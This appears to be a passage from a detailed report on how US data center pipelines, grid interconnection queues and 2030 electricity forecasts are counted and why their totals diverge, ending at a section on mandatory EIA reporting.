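Many planned data centers will never be built, yet trackers list far more planned capacity than operating capacity. In June 2026, Cleanview showed 331,732 MW planned in the United States, more than ten times the 31,255 MW in operation. Building a tenth of the planned capacity would double the country's operating capacity, and building half would increase it more than sixfold. The usefulness of a planned total therefore depends on how far along a project has to be before it counts.

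### What each stage proves

Most large projects pass through the stages below, though the order varies. For example, some developers clear land before they have a contract for power.

| Stage | What it proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Somebody wants to build | There may be no land, money or customer |
| Land | The developer has a site | The site may lack zoning approval or power |
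| Grid request | The developer wants power there | The same project may be in other queues |
| Permit | Officials have approved specific work or equipment | The developer may change its plans |
| Signed power contract | Both sides have made commitments | New lines or power plants may be late |
| Construction | Somebody is spending money on the site | Work may pause, or power may not arrive |
| First power | Part of the site can run | That part may be small |
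| Installed chips | Computing can begin | Other halls may be empty |
| Full build-out | The whole plan exists | Little, but this can take many years |

An announcement is the weakest evidence that a data center will be built. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found no sign of work in satellite images and little on the company's website except a contact button. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data center tracker. They also note that it can take more than four years after buying land to deliver a data center.

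Even a site under construction may not open on schedule. Cleanview lists Stargate Jupiter in New Mexico as under construction, with 2,450 MW at full build-out. The campus was to generate its own power from gas turbines, but Oracle withdrew the permit applications in April 2026 and applied for fuel cells instead. The fuel cells need gas from a new pipeline, and the state has refused to let it cross state land. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

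First power can also cover only a small part of a site. In March 2025, the developer building a 300 MW campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius planned to have 100 MW ready by the end of the year. Satellite images from mid-December showed enough cooling for about 25 MW. A tracker that marked the whole campus as operating would have overstated the operating capacity about twelvefold.

### Inclusive and strict trackers

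Cleanview adds a project when its first public filing appears. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and Epoch thinks the site has a significant chance of being finished. In practice, this limits most of Epoch's future coverage to the next two or three years.

An inclusive list gives earlier warning, which matters because the grid takes longer to build than a data center. According to Xie and colleagues, a large AI site often takes 12 to 24 months to build, while new power plants and transmission lines take 3 to 7 years. If a utility waits until construction starts on an 18-month project and then needs five years to build a transmission line, the line will be finished three and a half years after the data center. Earlier warning also helps residents, who have more influence while a rezoning application is pending than once a campus is half built.

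Counting data centers while they are still planned gives early warning, but a few very large, doubtful projects can dominate the total. Nine of the largest planned projects on Cleanview's June list added up to 63.75 GW, twice the country's operating capacity, and six of the nine had no expected opening year. The largest, a 9.7 GW project in Utah, exceeds all the capacity that US developers added in 2025, which was 8.5 GW according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). A missing date doesn't mean that a project is idle, since two of the six, Nscale's in West Virginia and Nexus's in Texas, were under construction by December.

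Published totals vary greatly with the stage of planning they cover. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie has published figures for several stages. Some appear in its *US utilities have committed to 116 GW of large load capacity growth*, and Techstrong IT reported others. EEI, the trade association for investor-owned electric companies, keeps a list of publicly announced projects, which includes large factories (EEI, 2026).

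| What the total covers | Source | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Power requested by US data center developers | Wood Mackenzie | 1,066 |
| Planned data centers, June 2026 | Cleanview | 332 |
| Proposed data centers under development, end of 2025 | Wood Mackenzie | 241 |
| Large loads that major utilities have committed to or that are under construction | Wood Mackenzie | 116 |
| Examples of announced large loads, September 2026 | EEI | More than 71 |
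| Large loads disclosed as under construction | Wood Mackenzie | 17 |

The largest figure is about 63 times the smallest. The totals also differ in date and coverage, but a headline writer could call any of them the "pipeline".

### How one project becomes several grid requests

A developer planning one 500 MW campus may ask four utilities for 500 MW each and plan to build wherever it can connect first. The four queues then hold 2,000 MW of requests for a 500 MW project. If a rival developer seeking the same tenant files its own 500 MW request, the total rises to 2,500 MW.

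Developers commonly propose more data centers than they build. In May 2025, Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who now runs a grid software company, told the trade publication Utility Dive that there were at least five to ten times more requests than data centers being built. Even Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google propose several times more projects than they are likely to need, Atkinson said, because they can't be sure which sites will get power and permits.

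Utilities have trouble removing duplicate requests because developers use vaguely named companies and confidentiality agreements to hide their identities. Zachary Ruzycki, who plans power supply for a Minnesota cooperative, said some of the requests it received could be duplicates, but there was no good way to tell which.

Karl Rábago, a former Texas utility regulator, told the same publication that developers will keep buying places in queues as long as a place costs less than the value of having it in case they need it. At the average rent that Batson reported, $141 per kW per month, 100 MW brings in $14.1 million a month. An extra request with a 1% chance of opening the site a month sooner is worth about $141,000 in rent, before costs, so a $100,000 study fee would do little to discourage it.

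Utilities discount these requests in different ways. The research institute EPRI surveyed 25 large utilities in September 2024. About 30% accepted the requested amounts but assumed demand would build up gradually. Another 30% reduced them according to signs of progress, such as land purchases, permits and signed contracts. At ten utilities, requests equaled at least half of current peak demand, but none of the ten expected data centers to exceed 35% of the peak within five years.

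### Campuses reported at full size

Phased campuses also inflate planned totals, because sources often report a campus's final size years before most of its buildings exist. Three campuses appear in both Cleanview's December ranking of operating sites and its ranking of sites under construction.

| Campus | Operating (MW) | Full build-out (MW) | Still to come (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,836 | 2,844 | 1,008 |
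| New Carlisle | 1,032 | 2,202 | 1,170 |
| QTS Richmond | 921 | 2,054 | 1,133 |
| Total | 3,789 | 7,100 | 3,311 |

Anyone who added the two rankings together would count 3,789 MW twice.

Counting a planned campus at its full announced size can also exaggerate delays. The developer CloudBurst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, with a first phase of 50 MW due in 2026. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some public estimates put all 1.2 GW in that year, 24 times what the company had promised. If the first phase slipped into 2027, anyone using those estimates would count a delay of 1.2 GW instead of 50 MW.

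The announced full capacity of a campus can also turn out too low. Xie and colleagues note that Meta announced its Hyperion campus at 2 GW in December 2024 and raised the plan to 5 GW of computing capacity in 2026. The new plan is about three times the IT capacity that Epoch AI projects there for 2028. Both figures may be right, but Epoch AI's is the one that helps a grid planner because it has a date.

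### AEP Ohio's requests after the new rules

Ohio is the clearest test of what happens when a place in the queue becomes expensive. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped signing up new data center customers in March 2023. Data centers on its system drew about 600 MW in 2024, while requests exceeded 30 GW, fifty times as much, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*. In July 2025, the state regulator, PUCO, approved a tariff (a set of prices and conditions) for large new data centers and ordered AEP Ohio to lift the moratorium.

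The tariff applies to new data centers of roughly 25 MW or more. According to the law firm Vorys, a developer must identify a specific site and own it or hold exclusive rights to it. A developer that cancels the project, or delays it by more than 12 months, must repay all of the utility's construction costs. JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* gives the fee for the initial study as $10,000 to $100,000. The largest commitment is in the power contract, for which AEP Ohio's press release, *AEP Ohio Proposal on Data Centers to Protect Ohio Consumers*, describes a minimum payment of 85% of the subscribed amount over 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up. After the ramp-up, a customer that reserved 100 MW would pay for at least 85 MW even if it used only 40 MW.

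The capacity requested from AEP Ohio then fell by 81%. Tomich (2026) reported in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* that 50 prospective customers were seeking 30 GW in the summer of 2025, and that interest was down to 5.6 GW by February 2026. Some later accounts, including BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), give the reduced total as 13 GW, which is probably an earlier count.

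The tariff very likely caused most of the drop, since the capacity of proposed data centers across the US grew by almost 160% during 2025. It is harder to tell how many of the lost requests were speculative, because a developer with a real customer might also have left for a state that asked for less money. The remaining total may still be too high, and Ohio manufacturers told Utility Dive that even the 13 GW was inflated. The best test will be how much of the 5.6 GW is running in a few years.

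AEP, the utility's parent company, had earlier applied its own discount when it reported expected demand to PJM, the regional grid operator. AEP started with about 35 GW of requests in Ohio and kept only those from customers that controlled their land and were ready to sign. It then counted 60% of each request, matching the minimum payment under the tariffs then in force. A 500 MW project that passed both tests would count as 300 MW. AEP argued that leaving out all unsigned projects created a circular problem, presumably because planners wait for contracts before they plan new lines, while customers won't sign until they know the lines are coming.

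### Texas's much longer queue

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of large-load requests in April 2026 and about 474 GW by August, roughly 90% of it for data centers. The state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. The 474 GW is the undiscounted total of requests, not ERCOT's forecast of demand.

Outside analysts heavily discount the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the April requests as "phantom" data center demand. Data centers then accounted for at least 87% of the queue, or 357 GW, which would leave about 46 GW of credible projects, or 13% of the data center requests. Techstrong IT cites estimates that about half of PJM's applications are credible and that the share in Texas is far lower. These are judgments that nobody can yet check against completed projects.

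Texas has tried to filter the requests one by one. A state law, Senate Bill 6, requires developers to document control of a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept mandatory cuts in their power use under some conditions. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that speculative filings slowed after the law introduced these requirements, but the queue still grew by about 16% between April and August. ERCOT has also begun a process called Batch Zero, which studies large requests in groups, but by November BloombergNEF had found no evidence that it was helping. In the summer, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the queue.

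The size of the financial commitment may explain why Ohio's queue shrank and Texas's didn't. The research firm Enverus estimated that Ohio-style rates could add $10 million to the first-year costs of a 100 MW data center, Utility Dive reported. That is a hundred times Texas's minimum study fee. BloombergNEF also finds stronger evidence for financial commitments than for rules that only require a project to be mature. But it bases this largely on the size of queues, and most of the policies are too new to show whether data centers connect any faster.

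Other states are adopting similar rules. A database that the Smart Electric Power Alliance helps maintain lists 77 large-load tariffs, pending or in place, across 36 states. Regulators approved 29 of them in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years. In *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, Martucci (2026) reported in September that people involved in these efforts see three complications: public backlash against data centers, shifting state policies and the way utilities make their profits. Regulated utilities generally earn a return on the lines and power plants they build, so removing doubtful projects from their forecasts may give them less reason to build.

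### How many projects open on time

Goldman Sachs used facility-level schedules from the data firm Aterio, which tracks permits, official announcements and satellite images. Historically, about 72% of data centers scheduled to open within four quarters did so on time. For current projects, Goldman Sachs expects about 60% of the capacity due in the next year to arrive on time, and about 50% over the next two years. It attributes most delays to shortages of labor and equipment.

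Discounts for delays are easy to apply twice. Goldman Sachs describes 13.6 GW as "scheduled" for 2026. It also reports 2.2 GW completed in the first quarter and forecasts 11.5 GW for the rest of the year after adjusting for delays, for a total of 13.7 GW. The 13.6 GW therefore seems to include the discount already. Taking another 40% off would leave only about 8 GW, less than developers added in 2025.

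The research firm Sightline Climate found a similar record for 2025. Of the 110 projects due that year, 26% ran late and another 10% quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). If these groups don't overlap, the other 64% kept to their schedules.

Sightline's forecast for 2026 caused more argument. Latitude Media (2026) reported in February that Sightline had counted 140 projects worldwide due to add at least 16 GW in total, with only 5 GW under construction. Sightline predicted that 30% to 50% of large projects would be late. The other 11 GW could still be added, but only if construction sped up dramatically, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

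Some news outlets later turned this into a claim that half of the year's US data centers had been canceled. Sightline's research doesn't support that claim, because the firm had counted only nine cancellations, while its outlook covered 777 projects announced since January 2024.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also dispute the forecast of delays. They argue that Sightline mostly tracks large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed, and that just two of the biggest cloud companies have more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for buildings that these companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for colocation.

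A stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate, and SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in presenting its tracker as superior. Still, its criticism of the starting list is convincing. Anyone who accepted the announced date for Data City's 300 MW would count it as delayed, but SemiAnalysis never expected it in 2026. The two firms could agree about what will open and still report very different delay rates. Comparing each firm's January forecast with the gigawatts running on December 31 would be a fairer test.

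Cancellations have become more common since Sightline's count. *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (Reason, 2026) cites the news site Heatmap's finding that local opposition ended 20 projects in the first quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarterly record. It also cites a count of 2,788 projects in development. At 20 a quarter, opposition would end about 3% of them a year. Other projects may be canceled without an announcement, so the true rate is probably higher.

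Knuhtsen and colleagues say that opposition usually stops projects that exist only on paper and rarely slows well-funded ones already underway. But by late September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that opposition and shortages threatened even high-profile projects backed by big technology companies.

### What a withdrawn request means

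Counting only signed contracts can miss real demand. AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center contracts from March 2023 until the summer of 2025, so a count of new contracts there would have shown almost no demand during that period.

Fees can remove serious projects along with speculative ones. Large upfront payments are hardest on smaller developers, which finance construction themselves and sell the finished buildings to technology companies. Enverus estimated that tariffs like Ohio's could cut new requests by half, but it didn't show how many of the lost projects would have been built.

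Local opposition can also end a project that has customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250 MW campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and a change in zoning rules. If the would-be tenant rents space in another county, national demand for computing stays the same.

Wood Mackenzie expects utilities and grid operators to commit to about 28% of the 1,066 GW that developers have requested, or roughly 300 GW. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026) treats this shortfall as proof that demand forecasts were exaggerated, while CoStar News' *Power system development seen lagging far behind data center project demand* (2026) attributes it to slow permits and equipment deliveries. The country loses little if most of the remaining 72% consists of duplicate requests, but if it consists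 of real projects that can't get transformers, companies will have to do without computing they wanted to buy.

Strict trackers can accept all of this, because they aim to predict what developers will build, not what customers want. Their counts mislead only readers who take a fall in the pipeline as a fall in demand. To measure demand, researchers would have to find out what happened to the requests, totaling roughly 24 GW, that left AEP Ohio's list. Some developers may already have had requests for the same project in other states, which would make the Ohio requests duplicates. Others may have filed new requests elsewhere after leaving, which would suggest the demand had moved.

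Outsiders can rarely trace projects this way, because one developer may use a different company name in each state. Utility Dive reported that Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, and Peter Freed, a former energy strategist at Meta, have proposed standardized queues that would show each project's features and status without naming the developer. If utilities also gave each project the same anonymous identifier in every queue, researchers could tell a duplicate from a project that had moved.

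## How the ambiguity carries into forecasts

Utilities have to order power plants and lines years before a data center opens, and their other customers may have to pay if the demand never appears. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes how an inaccurate forecast of electricity demand led a public power agency in Washington State to default on $2.25 billion in 1983, the country's largest default on public bonds. Forecasts of data centers' electricity use in 2030 now differ by hundreds of terawatt-hours. Part of that gap could come from what each forecaster counts, and part from disagreement about how fast demand will grow.

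### Three forecasts for 2030

Smith and colleagues project that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) projects that US use will rise by about 240 TWh, or 130%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies growth from about 185 TWh to 425 TWh. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects 380 to 790 TWh. Smith and colleagues give the IEA projection for 2030 as roughly 430 TWh and the EPRI range as roughly 390 to 800 TWh.

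| Source | Main input | 2024 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Server shipments | About 185 | About 430 |
| Smith and colleagues | Server and chip shipments | 192 | 649 (521–843) |
| Blanford and colleagues | Data center projects | 177–192 | 380–790 |

The three sources nearly agree about 2024, which suggests that their definitions differ little in practice. Smith and colleagues' figure for that year is about 4% above the IEA's. If definitions caused all of that difference and it stayed at 4%, they would explain about 17 TWh of the 219 TWh gap in 2030. The other 200 TWh or so comes from different growth forecasts. Smith and colleagues also attribute the gap to different assumptions about future shipments of servers and chips.

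The IEA's forecast is older, but its age doesn't fully explain the difference. In its April 2026 update, the IEA raised its world projection for 2030 only from 945 to 950 TWh, because it expects shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections to hold back the investment boom. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total US electricity use will grow by a little over 420 TWh in five years. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* attributes about half of that growth to data centers. Smith and colleagues expect data centers alone to add 415 TWh between 2025 and 2030.

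EPRI's scope is wider than Berkeley Lab's because it includes cryptocurrency mines, but its estimate for 2024 is no higher. Mines therefore can't explain much of the 410 TWh gap between EPRI's low and high forecasts for 2030. That gap depends mainly on how many planned projects companies finish. According to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, the low case assumes that most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will be running by 2030.

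Forecasts of data centers' share of US electricity are harder to compare than forecasts in terawatt-hours, because the share also depends on the national total. EPRI's high case of 790 TWh is 17% of US electricity, while the high case of 843 TWh from Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab is only 15.3%. EPRI's figures imply a national total of about 4,650 TWh, whereas Smith and colleagues use a forecast of about 5,500 TWh from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. That forecast implies that demand from everything other than data centers will grow by 24% in six years. If other demand grows less than that, data centers' share will be higher than 15.3% even if they use exactly 843 TWh.

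Some forecasts have a much narrower scope. OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026) reproduces a US Energy Information Administration projection of 446 to 818 TWh in 2050. The top of that range is below Berkeley Lab's high case for 2030, but the projection covers only servers. In Smith and colleagues' reference case, servers use about 65% of data center electricity in 2030. If that share held in 2050, the projection would correspond to 680 to 1,250 TWh for whole facilities. Chen, Zhou and colleagues' *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) forecasts 239 to 295 TWh in 2030, but covers only six companies' data centers worldwide.

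### From terawatt-hours to gigawatts

Grid planners need to know how much power data centers will require, so Smith and colleagues convert their forecast into interconnection capacity. They spread the year's electricity over 8,760 hours and assume that sites use 50% of their interconnection capacity on average:

649 million MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 74,000 MW, or 74 GW of average draw

74 GW ÷ 0.5 = 148 GW of interconnection capacity

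At 70% utilization, the same electricity use would require only 106 GW of capacity. The 42 GW difference is nearly as large as the total interconnection capacity of US data centers in 2024, which was about 44 GW by the same method.

Smith and colleagues also tested four changes to their assumptions. The table applies their conversion to each case.

| Case | What changes | TWh in 2030 | Average draw (GW) | Interconnection capacity (GW) |
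|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Nothing | 649 | 74 | 148 |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer AI accelerators | 578 | 66 | 132 |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last four years, not five | 590 | 67 | 135 |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | 76 | 152 |
| High Inference Energy | Inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle | 782 | 89 | 148 |

The High Inference Energy case has the largest effect on electricity use but none on capacity. It has the same servers as the reference case, and their connections are already big enough for them to run at full power, so only the average use of those connections rises, from 50% to 60%. A planner who applied the usual 50% to the case's 782 TWh would get 179 GW of capacity, about 30 GW too much.

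The range of 521 to 843 TWh combines the extreme values of all these assumptions with wider ranges for server lifetimes and for how busy training servers are. Smith and colleagues call it a stress test, since the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But the range leaves out technological breakthroughs, market changes and shortages of grid power, so the true figure could still fall outside it.

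The 50% assumption affects capacity more than the choice among the four cases does. Capacity ranges from 132 to 152 GW across the cases. Data center companies are trying to use more of each connection, and if they raised the average from 50% today to 70% by 2030, the country would need 62 GW of new interconnection capacity instead of 104 GW.

Other forecasters' gigawatt figures can also measure different things. EPRI (2026) gives a 2030 range of 45 to 94 GW in a set of slides, while Blanford and colleagues' brief on the same study gives 56 to 132 GW. The slides seem to show average draw, because their 2024 figure of 21 to 22 GW matches EPRI's electricity estimate for that year. The brief gives nominal IT capacity, which was already 35 to 44 GW in 2024. A reader who compared the slides' 2024 figure with the top of the brief's 2030 range could conclude that capacity will grow sixfold, although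 neither source shows growth of much more than fourfold.

CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported in July 2025 that the US Department of Energy expected the country to need 100 GW of new peak capacity by 2030, half of it for data centers. That 50 GW is close to the 52 GW increase in average draw that Smith and colleagues project, but only about half the increase they project in interconnection capacity. The two forecasts could therefore look almost identical or far apart, depending on which Berkeley Lab figure a reader uses.

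### Checking grid forecasts against chip supply

In their forecasts, grid operators and utilities start from developers' requests for power, while Berkeley Lab and the IEA start from equipment shipments. A data center needs both power and chips, so each kind of forecast can be used to check the other.

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), written for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, compared US forecasts with the supply of AI chips. The consulting firm added up forecasts covering about 77% of the US power system and found 57 GW of data center growth from 2025 to 2030. It estimated that each AI chip would need 1.5 to 1.75 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the growth would require an average of 5.8 million new chips a year. It also estimated that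 chipmakers could supply enough chips for 63 GW worldwide over the same period. To meet the forecasts, the United States would have to buy 90% of those chips, although it accounted for slightly less than half of world chip demand.

The firm concluded that utilities were forecasting too much growth. It used the lowest available forecast for each region and left out nearly a quarter of the country, which made its argument stronger. But its estimate of chip supply was much too low. It started with the 3.85 million chips that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023 and applied growth rates for the overall semiconductor industry, which gave about 4.6 million chips in 2024 and 7.9 million in 2030. Smith and colleagues report just over seven million AI accelerators in 2024 and project 19 million in 2030.

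Part of that error arises because London Economics didn't count custom chips as AI chips. Custom chips made up 27% of Smith and colleagues' 2024 total, or about 1.9 million chips, and account for roughly four-fifths of the gap between the two sources that year. By 2030, they account for a little under half of a much larger gap, and the rest comes from faster growth in GPUs. This comparison makes the older estimate look more accurate than it was, because Smith and colleagues' GPU figures appear to cover only the United States.

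With newer supply figures, the forecasts that London Economics criticized look feasible. The IEA cites estimates that memory production can support up to 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. If the United States received half of that, it would get up to 12.5 GW a year, more than the 9.5 GW a year in the utilities' forecasts. A shortage of chips therefore no longer rules out the forecasts, though they could still be wrong.

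The grid forecasts also had a definitional problem. They added up to less than 9 GW of data center demand in 2024, while 77% of Berkeley Lab's estimate of average data center draw that year would be about 17 GW. Utilities probably counted many existing data centers as ordinary commercial customers and listed only new or very large ones separately. Demand therefore seems to grow sevenfold, from just under 9 GW to 65 GW. If the same 57 GW increase started from 17 GW, demand would grow a little over fourfold.

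Chip supply is still a strong check on whether grid requests are realistic. The queue for large loads in Texas grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA, and had reached about 474 GW by August. Data centers account for roughly 427 GW of that. If the world's supply of AI servers is 25 GW a year, filling those data centers would take all of it for 17 years, or for more than eight years if servers needed only half of the requested power. The IEA's global forecast barely changed while the queue grew more than sevenfold.

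Forecasts based on chips have weaknesses too. Smith and colleagues compared successive forecasts from their suppliers and found that projected shipments for 2030 had fallen by as much as half, while projected revenue had risen. One reason is that designers keep putting more and larger pieces of silicon into each chip, so the number of chips can fall while the electricity they use rises. The market research firm IDC now forecasts advanced GPUs in units equivalent to Nvidia's B300, based on the number and size of the silicon pieces in each GPU.

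Chip orders also run out before 2030. They cover six months to two years, and IDC's forecasts become more uncertain after that. The *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* (Shehabi, 2025) says that orders and construction can support forecasts of three to four years, and calls longer ones "anyone's guess". Chip shipments also can't show which utility will have to supply the power, so grid requests are better for finding out where growth might happen, though shipments are better for setting a ceiling on the national total.

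### From 10 GW announced to AI computing power

Suppose companies announce 10 GW of new US data centers. How much AI computing power this adds will depend on how much of the capacity opens, how much of its power reaches IT equipment, how much of that equipment runs AI, and which chips it uses. The table assumes that the 10 GW is facility capacity, that the chips resemble those in current AI sites, and that the four factors are independent.

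| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity that opens | 10% | 60% | 6.0 |
| IT capacity as a share of facility capacity | 71% | 83% | 1.2 |
| AI's share of IT capacity | 25% | 92% | 3.7 |
| H100-equivalents (H100e) per megawatt | 789 | 1,395 | 1.8 |
| Total computing power | 141,000 H100e | 6.4 million H100e | 46 |

The 10% comes from Astrid Atkinson's upper estimate of ten requests for every data center being built, and the 60% from Goldman Sachs' forecast for capacity due within a year. The IT shares use Epoch AI's standard peak PUEs of 1.4 and 1.2. AI's share comes from an EPRI estimate, reported in ENGIE Resources' *Data Center Forecasts Continue to Rise* (2026), that AI uses 15% to 25% of data center electricity today. The 92% is AI servers' share of the growth in computing equipment's electricity use between 2024 and 2030, calculated from Smith and colleagues'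 figures and the rough estimate of 40 TWh for AI servers in 2024. The ratios of computing power to IT capacity come from New Carlisle and Lake Mariner.

The calculations are:

Low: 10,000 MW × 0.10 ÷ 1.4 × 0.25 × 789 ≈ 141,000 H100e

High: 10,000 MW × 0.60 ÷ 1.2 × 0.92 × 1,395 ≈ 6.4 million H100e

The low result is about half of what Lake Mariner has today, and the high result is more than four times as much as Colossus 2. Completion contributes most to this range. AI's share ranks second, but only because its low figure describes existing data centers, many built before the AI boom. New sites should have a much higher share. Raising the low figure for AI's share to 75%, AI servers' projected share of all computing equipment's electricity in 2030, triples the low result to 423,000 H100e. This shrinks the range from 46-fold to 15-fold and leaves completion as by far the largest remaining factor.

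Much of the sixfold range for completion comes from the ambiguity of "announced", which can describe a speculative grid request or a building due to open in six months. If all 10 GW were grid requests, the 28% that Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to would be a more suitable high figure, and the range would be less than threefold.

The result also depends on which kind of capacity "10 GW" refers to. If it is IT capacity, nothing needs to be deducted for cooling. If it is interconnection capacity, and sites draw on average 50% of that and 60% to 80% of their facility capacity, then IT capacity is only 4.5 to 6.9 GW after deducting cooling. The kind of capacity a company announced can therefore change the result by a factor of up to 2.2, more than the choice between Amazon's chips and Google's.

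The opening date is another large uncertainty. The IEA reports that leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by 30% to 40% a year. If that continued, a site filled with new chips in 2030 would have 2.9 to 3.8 times as much computing power as one filled in 2026 with the same IT capacity. A delay reduces computing power in the short term, but the site may therefore have more when it opens.

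### How earlier Berkeley forecasts fared

Berkeley Lab has studied US data centers long enough to show how a forecast can go wrong. In a 2007 report, the lab estimated that US data centers had used 61 TWh in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000. Shehabi describes the typical data center of the time as one an organization ran for itself, with servers that did little work, drew a lot of power when idle and often sat in rooms with a PUE of 2 to 3. If the trend had continued, electricity use would have doubled again by 2011, to about 120 TWh.

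Instead, growth in electricity use almost stopped. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report estimated only 70 TWh for 2014. Companies had learned to run several jobs on one server, and nearly all the growth in server shipments after 2010 went to hyperscale data centers, which kept their servers busier and cooled them more efficiently.

The 2016 report projected that electricity use would stay nearly flat and reach 73 TWh in 2020. Its scenarios with further efficiency gains were lower, down to about 40 TWh, while a scenario that held efficiency at 2010 levels added more than 600 TWh over the decade. The main projection seems to have been accurate for a while, since later estimates for around 2017 range from 60 to 80 TWh. But by 2023 use had reached about 168 TWh by Berkeley Lab's current estimate, and extending the flat trend would have missed more than half of it.

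Better categories would have helped more with the first turning point than with the second. Separating hyperscale sites from small server rooms shows why electricity use leveled off after 2007. It would not have revealed the later surge, because many of the new AI servers went into hyperscale data centers, which would have stayed in the same category.

The 2024 report projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. Smith and colleagues now expect 464 TWh that year, near the middle of the range. EPRI's new projections are also roughly consistent with that range through 2028, although EPRI bases them on construction projects instead of chips. This agreement is encouraging, but none of these forecasts can be checked against actual electricity use yet. EPRI's projections for 2030 are about 60% higher than the ones it made in 2024, and Xie and colleagues show that McKinsey raised its forecast for US capacity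 twice between March and December 2024.

### How much definitions matter

Koomey (2025), in *New report out today*, gives three reasons why future electricity use is uncertain: AI systems may become more efficient, demand for AI services is unpredictable, and factories can make only a limited number of chips and servers. None of these concerns the definition of a data center. On this view, arguing about the definition distracts from the possibility that the industry's electricity use will more than triple in six years.

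The national electricity forecasts mostly support this view. Smith and colleagues expect use to rise by 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030. A 10% error in the 2024 total would be only 19 TWh, and if the same percentage error applied in both years, it would not affect the growth rate.

But some definitional errors grow along with AI. Smith and colleagues counted all the world's custom AI chips as if they were in the United States. Even if half were abroad, this made their 2024 total only about 2% too high. Their High ASIC case assumes 15% more custom chips, which adds 15 TWh, and this implies that custom chips will account for about 100 TWh in 2030. If half of those chips are abroad, the 2030 total is 50 TWh, or about 8%, too high. That is still much smaller than the gap between Berkeley Lab's and the IEA's figures, but about as large as the effect of AI servers lasting four years instead of five.

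Definitions can matter as much as demand in forecasts made in gigawatts. Smith and colleagues' figures imply that data centers' power needs will grow 3.4-fold from 2024 to 2030, whether measured by average draw (22 to 74 GW) or by interconnection capacity (44 to 148 GW). Mistakenly comparing average draw in 2024 with interconnection capacity in 2030 would make the growth look like 6.8-fold, and the reverse would make it look like 1.7-fold. Those two results differ by a factor of four, while the high end of Berkeley Lab's range for 2030 is only 1.6 times the low end.

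## Whether legal definitions and compulsory reporting can settle it

A government can demand information that private researchers have to estimate, such as how busy inference servers are and which chips a site contains. Operators and their tenants already have most of this information in meter readings and equipment records. A law requiring them to report it under one definition could replace many estimates with measurements.

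Governments have had trouble counting even their own data centers, though. The US government ordered its agencies to report theirs, and a change of definition still cut the inventory by 44%. Private companies have more reasons than government agencies to refuse to report.

### Voluntary surveys and a lawsuit

In the United States, this is the job of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy. In a 2021 pilot, it approached 50 data centers and got nine responses. Nine sites are too few for a national estimate, and they may also have been unusually efficient, since operators of efficient buildings have less to lose by answering.

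EIA took a more forceful approach in 2024, using emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency mines. Kearney of Reuters reports that the agency halted the survey after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive.

The agency then went back to voluntary pilots. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced studies in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia–DC area, where it had identified 196 companies that operate data centers. It planned to ask each company about the energy use of at least one site. If every company answered for only one, the pilots would cover 196 sites, compared with 694 operating facilities in Virginia and Texas alone, according to Seets and Radde's figures. That many responses would be enough to test a questionnaire but not to measure a region's electricity use.

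The main purpose of the pilots was to test the questions. According to *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*, the pilots cover annual electricity use, on-site power generation, cooling, floor area and the type of data center, but not every respondent gets every question. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said the pilots had to be voluntary because of the kind of federal clearance it had used. The agency also told Warren that it planned a mandatory survey, and Warren's office (2026) announced the plan a few days later.

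### Form EIA-872

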